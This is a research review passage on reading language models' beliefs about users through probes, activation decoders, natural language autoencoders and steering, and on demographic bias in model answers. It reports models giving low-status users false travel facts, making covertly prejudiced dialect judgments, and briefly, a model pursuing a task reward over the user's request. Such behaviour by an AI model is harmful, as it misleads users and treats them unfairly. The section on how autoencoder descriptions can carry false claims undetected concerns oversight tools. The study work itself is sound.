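Probes for politics have used real text on a larger scale. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with 32 layers, on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a logistic probe at each layer to predict the writer's party. The paper reports each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and reached 0.945 in a later layer.

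When Tam showed the model one tweet at a time and asked for the writer's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam takes the gap between this accuracy and the AUC as a sign that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but the gap remains when both results are expressed as accuracy. At layer 18, the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores followed a normal distribution with the same spread, the best cut-off would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly.

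However, the probe had learned from a very large number of labelled tweets which subjects and slogans each party favoured in those years, while the model had to answer from a single tweet. A word-counting classifier trained on the same labels would have the same advantage, so comparing the probe with it would show how much of the gap comes from the model. The split between training and test sets also matters, because members of Congress post hundreds of tweets each. Unless all of a member's tweets are in the same set, a probe can do well by recognising individuals. It might learn that tweets about Kentucky and the yearly "Festivus" report come from Rand Paul, and so from a Republican.

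Politicians also want readers to know their party, which makes it an unusual attribute. In these tweets, the writer's party and the political slant of the text almost always coincide, so a probe's success doesn't show which of the two it has learned. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a follow-up, applied the same probe direction to 84 unfinished sentences, on subjects from abortion to the best way to cook a steak, and gave each one a partisan score. Those sentences have no Republican or Democratic author, so the score describes the text. To separate the writer from the slant, a researcher could test the probe on tweets in which a Democrat quotes a Republican at length. If the probe detects the author's party, it should still classify the author as a Democrat.

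### Ordinary users

The conversations closest to everyday use gave the weakest results. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections in which real people talked to chatbots and reported their own attributes. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The other collection has about 26,500 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers probed Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B layer by layer at the last token of each conversation.

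The probes beat both a random and a constant guess in some of the later layers for all but one combination of model, collection and attribute, but not by much. Proficiency in English was the easiest attribute to predict. With all the groups included, the highest macro-F1 scores were around 40 out of 100. With two groups of equal size, where a coin toss would score 50, the highest were around 70. In the role-played conversations, which also had two equal gender groups, the probe predicted gender correctly 94% of the time.

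Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that inferring attributes is much harder in realistic conversations than in synthetic ones. The comparison is inexact because the models differ and the real users were paid participants, many of whom started from a set question or were told to discuss something controversial. Still, the choice of model can't easily explain such a large drop, since both models are newer than Llama-2-Chat.

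Low scores may mean that the conversations contain little evidence about the users, not that the models fail to represent them. When the researchers directly asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, about the PRISM users, it did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. A single conversation about cafés may not contain enough evidence for any method to infer the writer's age.

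Garg demonstrates this effect in an experiment where the ceiling is known exactly. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires them to infer how much the studies' true effects vary. On a harder set of data, a probe's R² for a quantity that depends on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data were less informative. The normalised score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the model used the available information about as well as before, even though the raw score alone would suggest that it had stopped tracking the quantity.

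If probes do poorly on ordinary users because a single conversation reveals little about the person, they should do better with more text from each person. Training a probe on complete chat histories, like those Zaman and Garimella collected, would be a fairer test than training it on single conversations.

Subject matter is a problem for probes too. Younger PRISM users were more likely to talk about looking for a job, and people in Europe and the Americas were more likely to talk about pets. A probe for age or region could therefore do better than a blind guess by detecting the subject, even if the model inferred neither from it.

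### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would use texts by ordinary people who had recorded their attributes and were not writing to display them. Researchers would need to remove any message that states the attribute. They would also need to keep all of each person's texts in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising individuals.

Some of the test texts should come from people who don't write as their group is expected to. Lee points out that formal writing and older authors often go together in ordinary collections, so such data can't separate the two. A probe that detects formality would look like a probe for age. Lee's formal 17-year-old or a chatty 60-year-old would separate them. The researchers would train the probe on everyone and then test it on these people. A probe for formality would put the teenager in the oldest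 group. The texts would still need some other evidence of age, or every method would fail.

The wording floor should come from classifiers trained on the same labelled texts as the probe. Garg suggests reporting several floors, each using more information. For author attributes, the first could use only the topic, the second could add word counts, and the third could add strings of characters. If a probe for age beats the first floor but not the second, it has picked up information beyond the topic, but none that word counts don't also capture.

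With real text, the researchers would also have to estimate the ceiling, since setting it to 1 could hide a real result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that word counts predict gender with 65% accuracy, a probe reaches 70%, and no method could exceed 75%. The normalised score would be 0.14 with a ceiling of 1, but 0.50 with the true ceiling of 0.75. The researchers could estimate the ceiling by training the strongest available model to predict the attribute directly from the full text. That estimate might be too low, which would make the probe look better than it is, so they should report the raw accuracies alongside the normalised score.

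A further check is to train one classifier on the words alone and another on the words and activations together. If the second is more accurate, the activations must supply something the first couldn't get from the words. Garg did this with a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The classifiers had to predict the contents of each square. In place of words, they were given a record of where each player had placed discs, but not which discs had since been flipped. Adding the activations made no difference when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but raised accuracy from 81% to 99% when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The activations encoded the flips, but in terms of whose turn it was.

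The same could happen with authors. If a model groups people by stage of life, a linear probe for age in years might add little information beyond the words themselves, while a probe for "has young children" might add a lot. A fair test would try several labels for the same people before concluding that the model represents nothing about them.

Two controls would guard against other false positives. One is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, whose activations still depend on the words even though it has learned nothing about people. The other is to shuffle the labels, which shows how well the probe can do by memorising its training examples. Researchers should also record the activations while the model does an ordinary task, such as explaining what a supervisor wants, with no sentence about the user added at the end.

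A probe that passed all of these checks would show that the model had made an attribute easier to read than it is in the text, but not that the model uses the attribute. A probe can also detect only the attributes that someone thought to label. Researchers have tried to get around that limit with activation decoders, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

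## Can a model's beliefs about an author be read out in words?

An activation decoder outputs a description in words instead of choosing between fixed labels, so it can reveal an assumption about a writer that nobody had thought to test for. A probe for age can only output an age, but a decoder given the activations for the message from the ward might output "a nurse whose first language is Polish", even if its developers had never labelled any texts by nurses. However, a decoder is itself a language model, so it can produce a plausible description of a writer even if the model being decoded hasn't formed one. "Belief" here means an internal state that represents something about the writer and affects what the model writes, without implying awareness.

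### Training a decoder to answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. They trained a decoder on examples that each contained activations, a question and the right answer, much as developers train models to answer questions about images.

Knowing the right answer is hard because nobody can read it directly from the activations. Pan and colleagues used conversations in which an early instruction determines the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this data. A user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, then asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The decoder receives activations from the conversation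 and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

The decoder reads activations from another model, called the target model. It receives them in the positions where it would normally receive words, followed by the question as text. Training changes only the decoder. Researchers can also use the decoder to steer the target model, by calculating which change to the activations would make the decoder give a different answer and then making that change inside the target.

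### What a chatbot assumes about its user

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, applied LatentQA to beliefs about users. The work comes from Transluce, a research group. They built their training data in three steps:

1. They had language models write system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) that revealed one of 80 user attributes, such as exercising a few times a month. They paired each with a user's question whose answer depends on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat.
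2. They kept only the pairs in which the target's reply showed that it had assumed the right attribute.
3. They gave the decoder the activations from the user's question, without those from the system prompt, and trained it to answer questions about the attribute.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the second step left about 79,000 pairs. Because of this step, the decoder learns what the target model assumes, which may differ from the truth. Choi and colleagues call this assumption a revealed belief. If someone asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, its revealed belief is that the user is a woman.

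They then tested the decoder on PRISM, the collection of real conversations on which Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes did poorly. The decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly.

For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the gap looked much wider. The decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking the model directly gave 26% with an open question and 6% with a list of options. But 47% is no better than guessing between "man" and "woman" if the two are about equally common, so the result doesn't show that the decoder could tell the users' gender. Guessing would also be right far more than 6% of the time, so the model was probably avoiding the direct question. This supports Choi and colleagues' suggestion that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

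To find the smaller model's revealed beliefs about gender, the researchers asked it to write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and kept the conversations where both gave the same gender. The decoder for this model agreed with the revealed belief more often (73%) than with the truth (61%). This is the expected pattern, because a readout of beliefs should reproduce the model's mistakes.

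But such requests can create the belief they are supposed to reveal. When Choi and colleagues asked the model for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found no sufficiently neutral requests for the 70B model or for other attributes. The 73% is also hard to judge without a base rate for the model's revealed beliefs.

### Reading the model or guessing from the text?

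A decoder can be right about a writer even if the target model holds no belief about them. It might recover the phrase "since two years I work" from the target's activations for the ward message, then infer a Slavic first language itself. Or it might recover nothing useful and guess a common language that happens to be right. Neither answer would show what the target had inferred.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA decoder reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations averaged 64% accuracy across six kinds of question. Llama itself, given only the text, also averaged 64%. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. When they gave these reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama,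 it again averaged 64%. The decoder therefore needed no information from Llama's activations beyond the text Llama had read.

Li and colleagues also tested the decoder on information that only the target had learned. They trained targets on three versions of a set of biographies of invented people. In the first, each person's attributes fitted the stereotype suggested by their name. In the second, the attributes were shuffled between people, and in the third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The table shows how often the decoder gave the answer the target had learned.

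| Attribute | Fits the name | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Favourite board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |
| Favourite music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Favourite food | 19% | 3% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when the name gave a clue. When it read the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. The zeros in the last column are less informative, because the decoder would have had to produce attributes it had never seen.

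In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts only to the decoder. The decoder then named people's favourite food correctly 45% of the time, although the target had no such information. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of this was luck.

These experiments concern facts that a model memorised in training, while a belief about a chat user comes from the conversation, so they don't show that Choi and colleagues' decoder was guessing. But inferring a country from a name is much like inferring a first language from missing articles, and a decoder that starts as a copy of the target can presumably do both. Asking the target directly is not a strict enough comparison, because the target may decline to answer. A better comparison, equivalent to a wording floor, would be a copy of the target trained on the same questions but given the text instead of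 the activations.

Later decoders of this kind, often called activation oracles, have the same difficulty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list invented answers and vagueness as important problems, and warn that decoders are hard to evaluate because they may simply be recovering the text. In an informal test reported in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a decoder caught two of three factual errors in a model's description of a film, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

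*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a useful control for checking whether a decoder invents its answers. The target model has a hidden concept, such as a secret word, and the researchers record its activations while it answers unrelated questions like "What is 15 times 27?" If a decoder often names the concept from those activations, it is relying on its own bias or making the answer up. Researchers could use the same control to test a decoder that infers a user's nationality, since an arithmetic question contains almost no evidence of where the user comes from.

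### Changing the activations

Causal edits answer part of the objection, because they change the activations without changing the text. Choi and colleagues adjusted the target's activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder name a different attribute, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland as the user's country. When the decoder read every layer, the target's replies usually changed to match. When it read only a middle layer, its answer changed but the target's behaviour changed much less. The two decoders had been about equally good at reading attributes, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a decoder has found what drives the target's replies.

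In a separate test, the researchers chose the edit without using the decoder. They found small sets of neurons, individual units in the network, that strongly influenced which country the target assigned to a user. They turned up the "France" neurons while the target read messages suggesting other countries, such as one about eating kimchi stew every morning. The target became more likely to describe the user as French, and the decoder's answer changed roughly in line with the target's, although the decoder had never been trained on such edits.

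This is good evidence that the decoder recovers more than the words of the message, because the message was the same throughout. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the researchers set the neurons to between 10% and 90% of an extremely rare level of activity, and a belief based on a few missing articles might be much fainter.

### Limiting what the decoder receives

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the decoder's answers easier to check by restricting its input. An encoder first reduces the activations at each token to a short list of active concepts:

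a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations. W₁ and b give each of 32,768 concepts a score, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a list of numbers for the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer, and the decoder doesn't receive the original activations.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The target model read a passage, and the decoder used the concepts active at the end of it to predict the next words. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on Choi and colleagues' questions about users, leaving out those about gender and age. When tested on gender and age, the system did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that could read all the activations, as long as the first stage had used at least 36 million tokens.

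The concepts let a researcher check what an answer could be based on. In one example, the system prompt mentioned the user's "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The active concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which was in the text. This suggests that the target had linked the user with men in general, not just retained the word "male". But another language model wrote the concept labels, and a concept labelled "Jeff" may respond to other things too.

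Even with this restriction, the decoder could infer a user's gender from concepts about the topic, though the list makes such guesses easier to spot.

### Turning activations into text and back

All of these decoders need a question, and the question can suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the decoder may output "yes" because the question makes that answer plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders partly to avoid this problem. These autoencoders describe an activation without needing a question.

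An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original list of activations, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, meaning that it tries several descriptions and training makes the ones with lower error more likely. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

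This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" while reading a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It also taught the verbaliser to write as if it were reporting thoughts.

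The descriptions became more informative during training, and they could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the same tests, so these scores can't show that the target itself had inferred the attribute. A probe's accuracy has the same limitation when there is no wording floor to compare it with.

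### An English message answered in Russian

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers testing early versions noticed that the model sometimes answered English messages in other languages, including Russian, Spanish and Arabic. In one conversation involving suicide and self-harm, the user mentioned vodka in a message written entirely in English, and the model replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder over the conversation. Its descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, not English. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka", which the model could not yet have read because it processes text in order.

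The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian, so the obvious stereotype was not needed. This fits with the early references to Russian in the descriptions.

They also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions consistently mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbaliser with only a general bias toward mentioning foreign languages would not have picked the right one each time.

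Because the references often came before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect subtle signs of a prompt's original language, because they would help it predict the response. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

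Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes these data as the cause. The research paper says more cautiously that they corroborated the hypothesis. A more direct test would have been to retrain the model on corrected data and check whether the problem disappeared, but the paper doesn't report one.

The case shows how an open description can lead researchers to something they would not have thought to ask about. It is less clear that the model had a belief about the writer. Training on the faulty data rewarded it for predicting the language of the response, so its activations might have encoded only that the reply would be in Russian. The verbaliser could have added the non-native speaker when it described those activations. The word swap, the five conversations and the training data fit either interpretation.

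The verbaliser might also have inferred some of this itself. Anthropic's verbalisers usually start from earlier versions of Claude models. If one of those versions was trained on the same faulty data, the verbaliser could have picked up traces of the user's wording and inferred "Russian" from them. The target's reply shows that it eventually settled on Russian, but not that it had done so as early as the descriptions suggest.

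### What a good reconstruction leaves open

Reconstruction is meant to keep the descriptions accurate, since a false description should make the activations harder to rebuild. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. Similarly, a postcode identifies a street without describing it.

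*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence for this. When the researchers used a description to pick out its activation from 40 candidates, they succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. After they made one claim in each description false, they still succeeded 94.9% of the time. The false claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between activations, by only 0.06 degrees, while substituting a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. If one false claim among many increases the error so little, training does almost nothing to discourage it. A description that was wrong only about the writer's first language could still score very well.

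*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for claims about the input text, which are easy to check. For a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across several tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

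The repeated references to Russian pass the recurrence test. But the researchers established that test using claims about what a text says, not what a model believes, and a biased verbaliser could repeat the same mistake at every token.

More training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) found that unsupported details increased during standard training. They studied different models (Qwen, Gemma and Apertus), which may explain the disagreement. They limited the increase by training descriptions to distinguish between distributions of possible activations instead of rebuilding a single activation. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*,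 2026) reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, but found that extended training could make autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

Editing a description tests more directly whether the target model uses the information described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" and replaced its references to rabbits with references to mice. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the edit succeeded only about half the time. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a task made Claude much more likely to follow the user's request instead of pursuing the reward.

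The same method could test the belief about the Russian speaker. Researchers could change the writer's first language from Russian to Spanish in the description, leave the user's message unchanged, and see which language the model replies in. A Spanish reply would show that the model can use this information, but the edit might have changed the language the model planned to reply in rather than its belief about the writer. To distinguish these, researchers could ask the model to answer in English and check whether it still explains things as it would to a Spanish speaker.

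## Does a model change its answers according to who it thinks is writing?

Language models give different answers when the cues about a writer change, and some of these differences leave people worse informed. Showing that the model's beliefs about the writer cause the differences is harder, because a name, a dialect or a favourite sport also changes the words of the prompt. Those words might affect the answer even if the model infers nothing about the person. To separate these explanations, researchers either change the model's activations without changing the text, or change one cue in the text and keep the request the same.

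### Why a model may not use what a probe can find

A probe can use any direction in the activations that separates two groups, but the rest of the model may not respond to that direction. In simplified form, a later layer multiplies the activations a by a table of weights W. Suppose that v is the direction the probe uses, and that Wv = 0. Then, for any number N,

W(a + Nv) = Wa

Moving the activations along v makes no difference to that layer, although the probe still works perfectly.

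*It's How You Ask* may describe a model that detects information about the writer but doesn't use it in its answers. The researchers added "Sign off as [name]" to requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, using common American men's and women's names. A probe identified the name's gender with 0.72 accuracy, but the name had virtually no effect on the complexity or style of the replies. However, the probe used activations from a small Llama model, while the replies seem to have come from GPT-4, so the two results may not describe the same system. The model also had to use the name to sign the letter.

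### Steering as a test of use

Steering tests use more directly. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model answers,

a′ = a + Nv

where N sets the strength, then compares the answers that the same message gets under different settings.

Chen and colleagues took their directions from the weights of their probes for Llama-2-Chat-13B. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, one steered towards each of two contrasting groups, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which group. The table shows how often GPT-4 matched them correctly. Guessing would be right about half the time.

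| Attribute | Groups compared | Control probes | Reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | older adult, adolescent | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | female, male | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | college, some schooling | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | high, low | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The reading probes, which used the added sentence about the user, were slightly better at predicting the attributes, but the control probes were better at changing the answers. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model.

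Some of the changes affected facts as well as tone. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user to low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. A person on a tight budget might welcome a cheaper connecting flight, but not false information about the alternatives.

The success rates don't measure how often a user's attributes affect ordinary answers, because the researchers chose questions where those attributes were likely to matter. GPT-4 also had to rely on its own associations with each group, so a success for gender may mean only that one answer fitted a stereotype of women better than the other.

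### What people saw on the dashboard

Chen and colleagues then let the 19 people in their user study see and change these settings. Each participant used an ordinary chat window for one task, a dashboard showing the inferred attributes for another, and a dashboard with controls for the third. Overall, the inferences were no more accurate than making the same guess every time.

The researchers saw several cases where a probe's wrong inference about a user matched how the model was treating them. The dashboard showed one man, who had not mentioned his gender, as female while the model kept suggesting dresses. No one had steered the model towards "female" beforehand, so these cases are some evidence that the probes track something the model uses even without steering.

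Nearly half the participants found answers they considered biased. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the model shortened the trip to eight days when he lowered the socioeconomic setting. Three participants got longer and more detailed answers with gender set to male. A woman who got better answers with the male setting said she was sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile.

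These are anecdotes from people who knew which setting they had just changed and may have been looking for an effect. The participants still wanted the controls, although five found it uncomfortable to see the model's inferences about them.

### Can steering create the effect it is meant to detect?

Steering shows that a model can respond to a change in its activations, but an ordinary message might never produce such a change. Steering too strongly can also ruin the model's output. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, steered three open models towards particular groups. As the strength increased, the answers mentioned the group more often and eventually consisted only of its name. In *It's How You Ask*, steering along the direction for gender-associated wording produced coherent text only within a narrow range of strengths.

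The direction may also encode more than the attribute it is named for. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on invented conversations, in which users of low socioeconomic status may often have asked how to save money. Adding that direction could have much the same effect as adding "I want the cheapest option" to the message. The answer would then change even if the model had no representation of the user's social position.

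A fairer test would make a change no larger than the cue itself makes. Suppose a model gives the writer on the ward a simpler explanation than it gives when someone corrects the missing articles. Let a be the activations for the original message, a₀ those for the corrected one, and v a direction of length 1 that is supposed to represent a second-language writer. The researcher would replace a with

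a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·a₀)v

This changes the amount of v in the activations to match the corrected message and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model then stops giving the simpler explanation, it was using v. If it still gives the simpler explanation, the missing articles were affecting the answer in some other way, regardless of the probe's result.

*It's How You Ask* reports a cruder version of this test, called activation patching. The researchers replaced all the activations at one layer with those from a reworded version of the same request, which keeps the activations within a natural range. Patching the first eight layers changed the model's predictions most. But patching transfers every difference between the two requests, so it can't show that the model was responding to a belief about the writer.

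The objection therefore limits what steering can prove by itself. It doesn't apply to experiments where a cue changes an unsteered model's answer, although those experiments have to address the possibility that the words affected the answer directly.

### Names, jobs and sports

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) combined both kinds of experiment. They trained probes on four open models using messages in which invented users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone from a different group, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that a probe couldn't succeed only by detecting the word "rich". They then applied the same probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation.

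For Magistral, a French model, the probes separated men's from women's first names with an AUC of 0.989, where 0.5 is chance. Across occupations, the probes' gender scores closely followed the share of women in the American workforce, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class scores correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.40 to 0.70. The probes had learned from direct statements, so the link between nurses and women must have come from the language model rather than the probes' training examples.

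Steering the models along these directions changed their guesses about the user. For example, steering along the race direction switched a model's guess about where the user's parents came from between France and Nigeria. But that question is about the user's identity, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the same direction affects advice.

The unsteered tests did involve advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 to choose between two jobs, one stereotyped as a man's and one as a woman's, for a user whose favourite sport appeared in the system prompt as a stored memory. When the sport was associated with men, GPT-5 chose the man's job 82.7% of the time. The paper gives a figure of 62.5% for sports associated with women, but is inconsistent about what it measures. The sport made a difference of about 20 percentage points if the figure is how often GPT-5 chose the man's job,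 or about 45 if it is how often GPT-5 chose the stereotypical job, here the woman's, as a caption suggests.

When users instead asked for the same advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused over 98% of the time. A developer who tested only direct statements of gender would have missed the effect of the sport.

But a sport is an ambiguous cue. Someone who boxes may enjoy physical work, so a model could recommend carpentry over hairdressing without inferring that the user is a man. First names are a cleaner cue because a model can infer little about a person's interests from them except through the groups they suggest. Given only a user's first name, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to those with male-sounding names.

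This is consistent with the finding that names in a sign-off had no effect, because the complexity of an email and the choice of a sport are different outcomes, and a model may use gender for one but not the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti leave open whether cancelling the gender direction would remove the difference in recommendations, so the link between the internal state and the advice is plausible but unproven.

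### When interests contradict what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how stereotyped interests affect a conversation. Their simulated users asked Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 for advice over six rounds. The users mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup or beer. Only some users first stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status.

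When users hadn't stated their race, the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations involving stereotypically Asian interests. For Llama, the figures were 0% and 24.6%. The probes were not wholly reliable, since those for Gemma and Llama drifted towards classifying users as children even in neutral conversations.

Asking the models directly revealed almost none of this. When asked questions like "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. That request more or less forces a guess, so the story shows that the model can use the cue, but not that it would when giving advice on a tax return.

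The clearest errors came when users' interests conflicted with the gender they had stated, such as when a user said he was a man but talked about clothing design and similar hobbies. Even though these users had stated their gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with their interests 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than after neutral conversations. This held for every combination of genders.

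The researchers tried to correct this by steering the model's activations. Steering towards the group the user had named worked well, and answers mentioned that group more often. When the user hadn't named a group, the researchers steered towards a "no information" class that the probes had also learned. This generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

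The failure suggests that the "no information" direction doesn't remove the model's assumptions about the user. The probes learned it from introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions", so it may represent a bland opening more than an absence of assumptions. Removing an assumption seems harder than replacing it with another, which is a problem for the many users who never say who they are.

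### Wording associated with women

The main experiment in *It's How You Ask* took 427 real requests for workplace documents and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One rewrite added features that earlier research associates with women: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). The other removed them. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task.

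Across four models, requests worded in ways associated with women generally led to plainer and less formal documents, most clearly for emails and job applications. According to the abstract, the documents were also shorter, but a clear difference in word count appeared only in GPT-4's emails. The documents did not differ in politeness, even though one set of requests was far more polite than the other.

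The simplest explanation is that the models copied the style of the request. The researchers argue against this because the complexity of a request never explained more than 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. But that rules out only a close match on the same measure. A change in wording can also change the task slightly. In one example, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together", and the model began its reply by saying it would be happy to help. If the measurements covered the whole reply, friendly remarks like this would have made the document look less formal.

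The researchers suggest that models may use such wording as a proxy for gender, but it is more likely that the models respond to hedges and collective words directly. In the researchers' own test, a woman's name at the end of the letter had virtually no effect. If an inferred gender were driving the replies, the name should have had some of the same effect as the wording, unless the model took it to be someone else's. A probe could tell the two kinds of wording apart almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that the model inferred gender, because the wording is already in the prompt. Women would still get plainer documents on average if they used hedges and collective words more, and so would a man who hedges.

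### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. For a tweet t, they put it in a sentence v(t), such as "a person who says t tends to be", and measured

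P(x | v(t))

the probability that the next word would be x, for instance "lazy" or "intelligent". They then compared this probability between the dialects. In one set, each standard tweet was a translation of an African American English one, so only the dialect differed.

The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives that were more negative than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of the comparison surveys, which began in 1933. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for users of African American English and 22.8% of the time for users of standard English.

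GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked the words "African American" only with positive adjectives but linked African American English only with negative ones, so they would not have seemed prejudiced to someone who asked about race directly. The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and found that training on human feedback had made the stereotypes about the named group more favorable, but not those about the dialect. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but also more prejudiced against it.

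If the models had inferred that the writer was African American and then used their associations with that label, their judgements should have been positive. The judgements were negative, so either the models linked the dialect directly to the negative adjectives, or post-training had masked the associations with the label and left others in place. Appalachian English and text with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard text doesn't explain the result.

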